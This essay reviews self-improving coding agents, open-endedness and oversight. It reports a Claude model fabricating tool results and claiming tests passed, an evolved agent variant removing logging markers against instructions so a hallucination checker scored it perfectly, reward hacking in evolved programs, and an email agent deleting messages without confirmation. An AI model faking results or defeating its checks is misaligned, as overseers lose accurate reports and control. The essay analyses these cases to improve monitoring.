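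Weaker ancestors contributed to the best agent. Two agents in its lineage, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their later descendants outscored every earlier agent. A greedy search would have abandoned both. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), builds on this by guiding the search with a measure of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

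The improvements were conventional. The agents learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, to try again if a solution changed only the tests, and to write several solutions and have a model pick one. An experienced engineer could have predicted most of these kinds of changes, but not which variant would introduce them.

The changes also don't look like tricks for passing SWE-bench, which was a real possibility because o1 saw the benchmark's private tests when it proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes and found no memorized solutions. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved program solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original. The evidence from Polyglot is weaker. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent. The researchers count this as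 generalization too, which seems generous.

### The variant that removed the markers

When its context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed, though none had run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, explains that these invented results stayed in the agent's context, so the agent continued as if its changes had passed the tests.

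Zhang and colleagues ran a separate 150-round search to fix this. They tested each variant on three SWE-bench tasks and scored it on false reports of tool use, not on tasks solved. The program around the model added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitates such a log tends to copy the markers too, so the checker looked for them in the model's own text. On each task, a variant earned one point if its text had no copied markers. If it earned that point, it could earn a second for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score, out of 2, was the average over the three tasks.

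Variant 96 scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the text. Variant 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the starting agent. It had replaced the markers with a differently labeled record of each tool call, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checker found none, whether or not the model was still inventing results.

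The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the checking code wasn't enough here, because the agent could edit the code that contained the markers.

The archive also made the change traceable. It records each variant's parent and the exact lines of code that changed, so people could see the markers disappear between one version and the next. Sakana AI credits this record for the quick discovery. Neither account describes an automatic alarm.

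According to a comment, the new code uses a structured format "instead of text markers". This looks like ordinary tidying, and the code alone can't show whether the model was trying to defeat the check, but the search would favor the variant either way.

### Did the archive or the score cause it?

I think the score is a better explanation than the exploration bonus. Removing the markers raised variant 114 to the top because an agent scored the same whether it had stopped inventing results or its inventions had become undetectable. The archive would have stored the variant anyway, and the variant had the same exploration factor as any other agent without children. The GenProg candidate that deleted its answer files exploited a similar gap without any exploration bonus.

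Exploration may still have provided the opportunity to remove the markers. If the variants are numbered in the order they were created, variant 96 already existed when the search made variant 114 from a parent one change away from the initial agent. A greedy search would have been modifying variant 96 by then, but it might have removed the markers from that agent's code instead, so we can't tell from this whether it would have avoided the problem.

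Exploration can also limit the damage after a variant cheats. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single cheating program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its trick through the whole population. In the extreme case of a greedy search, every later variant would descend from the cheat. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule counters this by halving an agent's weight in parent selection after one working child and reducing it to a tenth of the original after nine.

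An experiment could separate these effects by varying how parents are chosen and how false reports are detected. Researchers would choose parents either greedily or with the exploration factor, and detect false reports using either the editable markers or a record of tool calls kept outside the agent's code. They would run all four combinations many times from the same starting agent, then count how many variants tamper with the log and how often one of those variants scores highest. If the flawed score is responsible, tampering should raise a variant's score under both ways of choosing parents, but not when agents can't edit the record. If exploration is responsible, it should produce more tampering than greedy selection does with the same score. A group with randomly chosen parents would show how often a model removes the markers when selection doesn't favor doing so.

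This wouldn't be very expensive. At the paper's prices, testing a variant on three tasks costs about $17.50, so testing 150 would cost about $2,600, plus the cost of writing the changes.

A case in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes, suggests that both causes can work together. Researchers used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, and a second model scored the answers. The search also found prompts that made the scoring model label safe answers unsafe. The account attributes this to direct optimization of the score, but adds that the mutated prompts were unlike any of the scoring model's usual inputs. A search that keeps many unusual candidates probably has more chances to find inputs that a scorer gets wrong. The researchers switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring each one, and it was harder to fool.

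### Searching for programs instead of agents

Many related systems use a language model to evolve some other program, such as a scheduling method, and don't change the agent itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a model that alters the better programs in a population and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores the results. Its archive is more selective than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only top-ranked, correct programs go back into the database, and that AlphaEvolve maintains variety with MAP-Elites or with islands, which are separate populations that evolve side by side.

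In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) added a test of novelty. Before running a new program, their system turns its code into an embedding and compares it with the other programs on the same island. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the program is meaningfully different, and the system discards it if it isn't. The filter removes near-duplicates but doesn't reward greater novelty, so a program with a similarity of 0.2 gets no advantage over one with 0.9. A program that passes must still score well to have many descendants.

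On a puzzle about packing 26 circles into a square, the filter greatly improved the search, while adding a language model's judgment helped little. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution within 150 attempts. Even with the filter, the system's changes mostly stayed close to the starting program in a set of programming contests, where it improved existing solutions by about 2.3% on average.

Archives may get more credit than they deserve. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that sampling solutions independently from a model can often match evolutionary search while generating a fraction of the text. If so, some developers could do without an archive.

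The amount of code a model is allowed to change seems to affect cheating more directly. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that letting a model rewrite whole files made reward hacking more frequent and more subtle than restricting it to marked edits. One program was supposed to balance work among the experts, which are parts of a large network, but it got a high balance score by assigning zero weight to 97% of them. In another case, a missing memory limit was supposed to trigger an error, but the program caught the error and kept running without the limit.

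Marking which code may be edited works only if software enforces the boundary. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), researchers evolved rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory to save space. Their evaluator didn't check that a program kept the permitted number of items, and OpenEvolve, the search software, didn't enforce the boundary around the editable code. Two exploits followed. The researchers responded to one by adding the missing length check, and to the other by discarding the final program and reporting an earlier one. ShinkaEvolve checks that protected code is unchanged and asks the model for a new edit if it isn't.

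### Changing what the search optimizes

If a flawed score is the main problem, researchers could try to improve the score during the search. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, had language models write many scoring formulas and combined them by a vote. Each formula ranks every design, and its weight in the vote is

max(median agreement with the other formulas, 0) × 0.9^age

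where agreement measures how similarly two formulas rank the designs, and age counts the rounds since a model wrote the formula. A formula with an agreement of 0.6 that is five rounds old gets a weight of 0.35, less than a new one with an agreement of 0.5. A formula that mostly disagrees with the others gets no weight. The method fails if most of the formulas share the same mistake, so another model reviews them and can adjust their weights.

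The search also rewards exploration by adding 0.1 × √*N*/(1 + *n*) to a design's quality rank, which lies between 0 and 1. *n* is the number of times the search has built on that design, and *N* is the total for all designs. When *N* is 400, a design the search has never built on gets a bonus of 2, and one it has built on nine times gets 0.2. This favors rarely used designs more strongly than the Darwin Gödel Machine does, because a large enough bonus can outweigh any difference in quality.

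The researchers applied this to programs that solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, then repeated the search with different objectives but the same exploration method. They measured the largest problem size, in variables, at which a program solved more than half of the test puzzles within a set budget. Every run started from a program that reached 453 variables.

| Objective | Largest size reached |
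|---|---|
| Combined formulas | 1,280 |
| Combined formulas, without the reviewing model | 905 |
| One formula designed by an expert, two runs | 2,560 and 640 |
| Share of puzzles solved at a single small size | 453 |

(The last run produced 62 new designs, the others 166 each.)

So the same preference for neglected designs led to anything from no progress to a more than fivefold increase, depending on the objective. Runs with the same expert formula also differed by a factor of four, so single runs are weak evidence. According to the study, combining formulas reduces reward hacking, but these figures measure progress rather than how often the agents cheated, so they only partly answer the question that the marker incident raised.

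### Agents that edit their own method of improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't change the step in which o1 proposes improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part for doing tasks and another for modifying the program, and it can rewrite both. Its initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

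The researchers ran each version five times. On a task of predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71. It stayed at 0 without an archive, and also when the original version of the modifying part wrote every change. The initial score was 0 partly because answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer.

Hyperagents choose parents with nearly the same formula, but replace the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three best scores. When that average is 70%, an agent that solves 70% of tasks has about ten times the weight of one that solves 40%, all else being equal, compared with only three times under the old midpoint. Because the midpoint moves with the top scores, selection continues to favor better performance strongly as the agents improve.

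In another experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was initially random. In all five runs they soon wrote a well-known kind of formula that adds a bonus for neglected candidates to the score. Nobody had asked them to reward exploration, but an observer who had watched one run could have predicted that they would do so in the next. Average test performance was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the agents' own rules and 0.53 with the researchers' rule, but these differences could be due to chance.

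It was harder to predict how quickly an agent would become good at something new. When the researchers moved evolved hyperagents to grading olympiad mathematics, the hyperagents scored 0 at first, so a test of their current ability would not have shown their advantage over unevolved ones. After 50 rounds of modification, the best resulting agents reached a median score of 0.63, while agents produced by unevolved hyperagents stayed at 0. Nearly all of this advantage came from the part that makes the modifications, which had acquired a memory and a way to track results.

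### Does safety drift as agents change?

Most of these studies measure whether agents get better at their tasks. In 2025, *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* stated that no benchmark tracked safety over a long period of self-modification. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) has since tracked it in agents that save their experiences and consult them later. In a simulated household, agents saved experiences only from harmless tasks, and the researchers measured the attack success rate (the share of attempts to elicit unsafe behavior that succeed) after every 20 steps. The rate rose sharply at first and then leveled off, and none of the models returned to its initial level of safety. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

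This drift doesn't seem to need any reward for novelty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store interactions with good feedback and retrieve them in similar situations. An agent that once pleased a user by skipping a confirmation step might skip it again when the step matters. The agent is repeating what worked, which is close to the opposite of seeking novelty. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) offers several hypotheses about the cause, including safety training that is shallow and easily eroded, too much trust in past experience, and feedback that strengthens the agent's focus on completing the task.

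Agents that rewrite their code may drift differently from agents that accumulate memories. The Darwin Gödel Machine is well suited to testing this because it keeps every working variant and its ancestry. Researchers could give every variant the same harmful requests and see whether refusals become rarer with each generation, and whether they decline faster in lineages that continued because of the exploration factor.

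### What the safeguards caught

| System | Safeguards | What they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Sandbox, time limits, record of every code change | The record exposed the removed markers |
| Hyperagents | Containers without general network access, limits on time and memory, fixed evaluator, separate test tasks, public logs | Tracking code written by the agents exposed a paper reviewer that accepted 99% of papers |
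| ShinkaEvolve | Automatic check of protected code | Edits outside the permitted region |
| Vesper, from *Effective Harness Engineering* | A second agent reads each program that passes the tests | Suspected cheats, which then cannot become parents |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's sandbox could not have prevented the marker incident, because the variant changed only its own code, which it was allowed to do. The sandbox protects against other dangers. The system's code repository warns users that model-written programs may behave destructively, even though they are very unlikely to be malicious.

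Hyperagents can't edit their evaluator, task data or underlying model, and in the main experiments they can't edit the rule for choosing parents either. A record of tool calls would have been safe from editing if it had been part of the evaluator. Agents can still find answers that the evaluator wrongly accepts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the test tasks doesn't prevent agents from gaming the training score.

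They also warn that such systems could change faster than people can audit them. A person can read 150 code changes, but probably not 150,000. Vesper's approach is to have another AI agent read the changes, which helps less if the two agents' models have the same faults.

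## If a system always produces something new, can anything about it be predicted?

Self-modifying agents may change faster than people can read the changes, but more readers or better tools could in principle let people keep up. Some researchers make the stronger claim that nobody can predict a system that never stops producing new things, however much time they have. Their argument starts from a formal definition of an open-ended system.

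### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), a team at Google DeepMind, give this definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system turns out one product after another, such as aircraft designs or strategies for a game. An observer studies the products and keeps a model for predicting later ones. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how badly the observer predicts product number *T* after seeing only the first *t*. The system is *novel* to this observer if

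for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

and *learnable* if

for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

where E is the average over any randomness in the system. The novelty condition freezes the observer's knowledge at some moment and requires that, after any product, a harder one to predict will come. Learnability requires that seeing more of the earlier products always makes a given later product easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions.

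Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who reads another laboratory's papers. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to foresee and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper helps the student predict the next. A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned that every pixel is random, because no later picture is any harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels continues to surprise the observer, but it isn't learnable, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

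The definition of open-endedness excludes some systems that look inventive. According to Hughes and colleagues, a language model trained on a fixed set of data is not open-ended for anyone who can model that data. Raising the model's temperature doesn't change this, because doing so only replaces one fixed distribution with another. DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained on a pool of 25 billion task variants, kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

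Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is watching. Expert Go players could improve by studying AlphaGo's strategies, but later versions still beat them. An average player eventually learns nothing from a program that plays so strangely, so for that player it stops being open-ended.

### The argument that open-ended AI must be unpredictable

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues adopt this definition in *Position* (2026) and argue that open-ended AI is "inherently unpredictable". They first made the argument in 2025. The version they presented in July 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, keeps the derivation and adds formulas for harm and risk.

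Let *P*ₜ(*T*) be the probability that an observer frozen at time *t* gave to the product that actually appears at time *T*. Sheth and colleagues assume that a lower loss means a higher probability, which is true of the usual log loss, −ln *P*. From the novelty condition they then conclude that

for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[*P*ₜ(*T*)] > E[*P*ₜ(*T*′)]

In other words, the system will always go on to produce something the observer considered less likely. They imagine a system that makes scientific discoveries, most of them harmless but some useful for building biological weapons. Nobody can tell at the start which discoveries it will make, so they think nobody can tell whether its future products will be safe. They want safety research to come before deployment and argue that no design can maximize speed, novelty and safety together.

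### An observer who has stopped learning

In the novelty condition, every prediction comes from an observer who has seen only the first *t* products. Real overseers keep learning, and learnability means that this improves their predictions, but the definition doesn't specify by how much. For example, two invented systems, A with the loss 1 − *t*/*T* and B with the loss *T* − *t*/2, both satisfy the definition.

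| Product | A: observer frozen after product 10 | A: observer always ten products behind | B: observer frozen after product 10 | B: observer always ten products behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 95 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 995 | 505 |

With system A, the frozen observer's predictions get steadily worse, while those of the observer who keeps learning improve. With system B, both observers' predictions get worse, and continued learning only halves the decline. An overseer who knows that a system is open-ended still doesn't know which of these two it resembles.

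Hughes and colleagues discuss POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. It makes each new course by slightly changing an old one, so a course's ancestry is a good guide to what it contains. Systems that build their products this way are probably closer to A, at least for observers who track the ancestry.

A safety test before release is a frozen observer, though. The testers form their opinion at time *t*, and the certificate doesn't change when the system does. Sheth and colleagues make a good argument against such certificates, and they sensibly conclude that evaluation has to continue for as long as the system keeps changing. This would be manageable for system A, because an overseer who studies all the products so far each time their number has grown by a tenth keeps the loss below 0.1. No schedule would keep the loss that low for system B.

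### A loss that rises and stays small

The novelty condition requires the loss to keep rising but sets no level it must reach. In system A, the frozen observer's loss rises forever but never reaches 1. If this is a log loss ℓ and the observer always gives the actual product a probability of exp(−ℓ), that probability falls forever but never drops below 37%. When there are millions of possible products, giving the actual one a probability of at least 37% is an excellent forecast.

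Hughes and colleagues offer a second definition, which closes this gap. It replaces the loss with the number of binary digits the observer needs to describe a product, given the products already seen. Novelty then means that there is always a later product with a longer description. Lengths are whole numbers, so each increase adds at least one digit and the length eventually passes any limit, unlike the loss in system A, which only rises towards a ceiling. In an efficient code, a product that needs 100 digits has a probability of about one in 10³⁰.

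They conjecture that the two definitions are equivalent under suitable conditions, which evidently can't include a loss with an upper bound. Even a probability of one in 10³⁰ isn't necessarily alarming to an overseer, though. The exact wording of tomorrow's weather report is about that improbable, and people still plan their day around the report.

### Averaging hides the rare surprise

The step from loss to probability is mistaken. A higher log loss means a lower probability for a single forecast, but a higher average log loss doesn't always mean a lower average probability. Suppose an observer always gives one product a probability of 0.5. Another product varies from run to run, and the observer gives the version that appears a probability of 0.99 four times in five and 0.001 the fifth time. The second product has a higher average log loss than the first, but also a higher average probability,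 about 0.79.

| | Average log loss | Average probability | Geometric mean of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 four times in five, otherwise 0.001 | 1.39 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

The second product has twice the loss even though its average probability is higher. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that one outweighs four near-perfect forecasts.

This could happen at every step of an open-ended system. Suppose the observer is certain of product number *n* in all but one of *n* cases, and in the remaining case gives the actual product a probability of exp(−*n*²). The average loss is *n*, which grows without limit. The average probability is about 1 − 1/*n*, which rises from 90% at the tenth product to 99% at the hundredth. If the exponent is −(*n*² − *t*) instead, where *t* is the number of products the observer has seen, a longer history also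 reduces the loss, and the system meets both conditions of the definition. Under Sheth and colleagues' formula, the average probability must always fall again at some later point, but here it only rises.

The conclusion does hold for the geometric mean, which equals exp(−average log loss) and so falls when the average loss rises. The error is easy to fix, but the corrected conclusion allows for very different systems. One may be moderately hard to predict all the time, while another behaves as expected on 99 days and does something almost unimaginable on the hundredth. The second could easily be more dangerous, because people stop paying attention to a system that nearly always behaves as expected, so the error in the derivation is no reason to be less cautious.

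### Predicting a property instead of the product

A product can be as unpredictable as the definition requires and still have a property that anyone could have predicted. Similarly, nobody may know where an elevator will stop next, but anyone can predict that its doors will stay shut while it moves.

Hughes and colleagues describe an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go and predicts only how often AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, will win against it. New versions of AlphaZero may keep finding moves that astonish professionals, but the oracle's forecast never gets worse, so the program is not open-ended for the oracle. The observer chooses what the loss measures, and that choice can determine whether a system counts as open-ended.

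Someone responsible for safety could measure the loss only on predictions of whether a product is harmful, and would then hope that the system fails the novelty condition. Ideally, a system that designs drugs would be open-ended for chemists, while toxicologists could still predict whether its drugs are harmful.

The definition gives no assurance that this will happen, because it contains no term for harm. If we relabeled half of an open-ended system's possible products as dangerous, none of the predictions would change, so every inequality would stay the same. Two systems can therefore be equally novel and equally learnable even if one never makes anything dangerous and the other does so more and more often. The argument still shows that open-endedness alone gives overseers no reason to expect safety to be among the things they can predict. They need some other reason, such as a restriction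 on what the system can reach.

In their 2026 version, Sheth and colleagues try to account for harm. They define the risk of a future product as the harm an observer expects from it at time *t*, and say that certification fails if one product's risk is below an acceptable level and a later product's risk is above it. This defines failure but doesn't prove that it must occur. Taken literally, it also covers only the case in which the overseer already expects the later product to be dangerous. It leaves out the worse case, in which the overseer's estimate stays low and the harm turns out to be high. They accept that novelty and learnability alone don't settle whether a system's values will drift away from people's.

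Learnability doesn't ensure that people will discover a system's weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues write that novelty and learnability give "no guarantee of coverage". Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. Studying the program's games for years might not have revealed these strategies, because a system can keep producing new and instructive games without ever reaching the positions where it fails.

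### Foreseeing the win without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described a more familiar way of predicting results without predicting steps. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport even though he can't predict each turn. Likewise, a weak chess player can confidently predict that Garry Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster without being able to guess Kasparov's next move.

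*Vingean uncertainty*, a later article on the same idea, describes a thought experiment that is relevant to the loss formulas. A person playing Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov, writes down a probability for each move it might make. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities, so in any given position the person's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines. But the person expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason the person missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

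A measure of how well someone predicts each move can leave out what that person knows about the result. The loss in the definition of open-endedness has the same limitation if an overseer applies it to one product at a time but cares about where the whole sequence leads.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that even a novice who can't predict a chess program's moves knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. That prediction depends on what the program can affect and requires no understanding of chess. It would become unreliable if someone connected the program to a robot arm.

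The impossibility results in this area concern exact actions. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that people can't precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives. The intuition is that only a player as strong as AlphaGo could predict its every move. Noughts and crosses is an exception because people already know the best moves. The argument applies equally to a machine built only to win, with no reward for novelty.

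Predicting the result requires knowing the goal. Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and can find the way. Sheth and colleagues make a stronger argument here than in their derivation. They point out that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a fixed reward, so people can at least expect it to do things that score well, whereas an open-ended system has no fixed reward to base a prediction on. Similarly, if Yudkowsky's friend had promised only to drive somewhere new, Yudkowsky could not predict where they would end up.

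Some things about a system that always produces something new can still be predicted. Novelty search reliably reached the goal of a walled maze but hardly ever did so when two outer walls were missing. Someone who knew the reward and the map could have roughly predicted both results. When the environment is too large or too poorly understood to map, like the internet, it is much harder to predict where a system will end up if it is rewarded for novelty than if it has an ordinary goal.

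### Checking the product after it arrives

Overseers don't need to predict what a system will produce if they can examine each product before anything depends on it and discard the ones that fail. This works best in mathematics.

The invariant subspace problem is a recent example. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians use such lines to break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. For decades they didn't know whether something similar held in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. In December 2026 Anthropic released a proof that it doesn't. An internal Claude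 model had constructed a transformation that maps no closed subspace into itself except the origin and the whole space.

Nobody had to predict that construction to trust it. Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the site rebuilt the proof in isolation and that three separate checkers accepted it. The proof has no unfinished steps and relies only on three standard axioms.

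The auditors then unfolded the definitions in the formal statement to make sure it was about Hilbert spaces, something a proof checker can't do. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class with lengths but not necessarily angles. A correct proof about Banach spaces would have passed all three checkers without settling anything new.

Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) didn't state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. A formal statement is a specification, and a proof can satisfy it without giving people what they wanted, much as GenProg passed the tests for a sorted list by returning an empty one. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so a person who can't follow the proof may still be able to read the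 statement carefully.

Some results are easy to check even without Lean. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a map is built from polynomials and its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other polynomials can undo the map. Finding the counterexample took a lot of ingenuity, but a reader can confirm it with algebra by computing the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place.

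Checking works here because a proof has no effect before it is checked, whereas an action can do damage first. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent called OpenClaw that was working through a user's email under an instruction to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software that condenses the memory dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Sheth and colleagues present this as an example of unpredictability, but the agent was doing an ordinary task and had no reward for novelty. The user had chosen to check the agent's actions rather than predict them, and the check failed because it existed only as a sentence in the agent's memory. It would have stayed in force if the mail server had required the user's click before deleting anything.

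Proof checkers also test only whether something is true. A correct method for quickly factoring very large numbers would pass, and publishing it would break much of the encryption that banks and websites use. For the biological discoveries that worry Sheth and colleagues, showing that a method works comes close to showing that it is dangerous.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Two recent Lean proofs are similarly large. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. It follows the argument of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, which specialists have understood since the 1990s. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines. According to Novaknown, six checkers accepted it, but no human has read it and nobody can explain why it works.

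Both theorems are equally certain, but mathematicians can do more with the first. If they understand Wiles's argument, they can guess which other problems it might solve and where it will probably fail. They can't make similar guesses about the Riemann proof if all they know is that six programs verified it, which tells them only that the hypothesis is true.

Twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, made a similar complaint in September 2026, before either the Riemann or the Hilbert-space result. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is mathematicians' goal, and that companies harm the field by using famous problems as a benchmark.

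Under the formal definition, a stream of proofs that people can't follow may be novel to them without being learnable. Hughes and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that a system whose products outgrow human understanding may be unsafe and would no longer be open-ended for human observers. The label "open-ended" therefore stops applying when overseers are in most trouble. Checking proofs can still keep out false theorems, but it won't help anyone predict what the system will prove next or notice that it has begun working on something it shouldn't.

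### Research proposals

Lean can check a mathematical proof, but no equivalent exists for checking a proposed experiment. This matters for oversight because some laboratories want AI systems to propose and carry out safety research, and someone has to decide which ideas deserve money and computing time. If models could make that choice well, they could screen many new proposals, much as Lean screens proofs.

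In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. If each pair counted once, 60% is 55 correct choices, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The best of ten coin-tossers would do so about a third of the time, so a model's lead over chance is weak evidence of skill if it was the best of many. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

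The human figure shows that the task is hard for everyone. A model that disagrees with the experts may sometimes be right, but nobody can tell from the labels alone. Whether a proposal is good depends on what happens when someone carries it out, so judging it beforehand means predicting something new. A laboratory can check the judgment by running the experiment, but it can do that for only a few proposals, and it has to predict which ones are worth testing.

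## Can the search for novelty be kept within safe limits?

An experiment is a good way to judge a new idea only if the experiment does no harm. If it could cause harm, a designer can restrict the search in advance by not rewarding certain kinds of novelty or by not testing certain candidates.

### No reward for breaking the rule

In 2010 Lehman and Stanley introduced minimal criteria novelty search. It works like ordinary novelty search, except that every candidate has to pass a basic test:

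score(*x*) = ρ(*x*) if *x* passes the test, and 0 if it fails

where ρ is the usual average distance to the nearest neighbors. The correctness gates that some developers use when training language models to vary their answers follow the same principle.

In the maze without outer walls, plain novelty search wasted effort exploring the open ground outside. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius report in *Constrained Novelty Search* that minimal criteria novelty search did better in such mazes because it let only robots that finished inside the maze have offspring. This rule partly replaced the missing walls, although robots could still leave.

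The method breaks down if almost nothing passes the test. Every candidate then scores zero, and the search is random until one happens to pass. Lehman and Stanley suggested starting the search with a candidate known to pass.

### What a rule costs in variety

Liapis and colleagues tested several ways of enforcing a rule that maps for strategy games must be playable. Each map is a grid of open tiles, blocked tiles, player bases and resources. It is playable if open paths connect every base to all other bases and resources. The researchers measured the difference between two maps as the share of tiles that don't match. They ran each search 50 times, with a population of 100 maps over 100 generations.

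The rule is much harder to satisfy on larger maps. Out of a million random maps of each size, 30,000 small ones were playable, but only 852 medium ones and ten large ones.

| Map size | Search | Playable maps at the end, out of 100 | Variety among playable maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Plain novelty search | 10.9 | 0.599 |
| Small | Minimal criteria | 77.6 | 0.577 |
| Medium | Plain novelty search | 1.7 | 0.392 |
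| Medium | Minimal criteria | 55.2 | 0.567 |
| Large | Plain novelty search | 0.2 | 0 |
| Large | Minimal criteria | 31.8 | 0.540 |

(Plain novelty search often ended with fewer than two playable medium or large maps, which left nothing to compare.)

On small maps, the rule reduced variety by about 4% and produced seven times as many playable maps. These searches made new maps by randomly changing a single parent. When the program mostly combined parts of two parents instead, the rule reduced variety by 23%, from 0.523 to 0.402. So how much a rule reduces variety depends a good deal on how the search makes its candidates.

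On the larger maps, the rule made the search more productive, because plain novelty search spent nearly all its effort on unplayable maps. However, these figures measure variety only among playable maps, so they wouldn't show the loss if a rule excluded something useful by mistake.

A strict rule can reduce variety even among the candidates it allows. If the program discards every broken map, it also loses maps that were one change away from an unusual playable one. Liapis and colleagues therefore tried keeping two populations. Playable maps breed for novelty in one, while broken maps breed in the other to get closer to satisfying the rule. A broken map's distance from the rule is

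*u*₁/(*B*(*B* − 1)) + *u*₂/(*RB*)

where *B* and *R* are the numbers of bases and resources, *u*₁ counts the missing paths between bases, and *u*₂ counts those between bases and resources. For example, if a map has two connected bases and four resources, and one resource is cut off from both bases, the distance is 2/8, or 0.25.

The two-population method gives the search a direction even when no map is playable yet. When the program combined parents to make large maps, this method found playable ones in all 50 runs, while the minimal-criteria method did so in seven. Its maps were also about twice as varied. However, it deliberately keeps breeding candidates that break the rule, in this case unplayable maps. That is harmless for maps but could lead to expensive damage with robots.

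### Safe products and safe trials

A designer may want only the finished products to be safe, or may also want the search never to try an unsafe candidate. Minimal criteria meet only the first demand, because the program has to test a candidate before it can reject it. Testing an unplayable map does no damage, but testing an unsafe gait on a real robot can make the robot fall before the program rejects the gait.

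Reinforcement learning agents face the same problem if they learn about danger only from penalties. Lehman points out that starting with a safe controller doesn't solve it, because a randomly changed copy of that controller may be unsafe.

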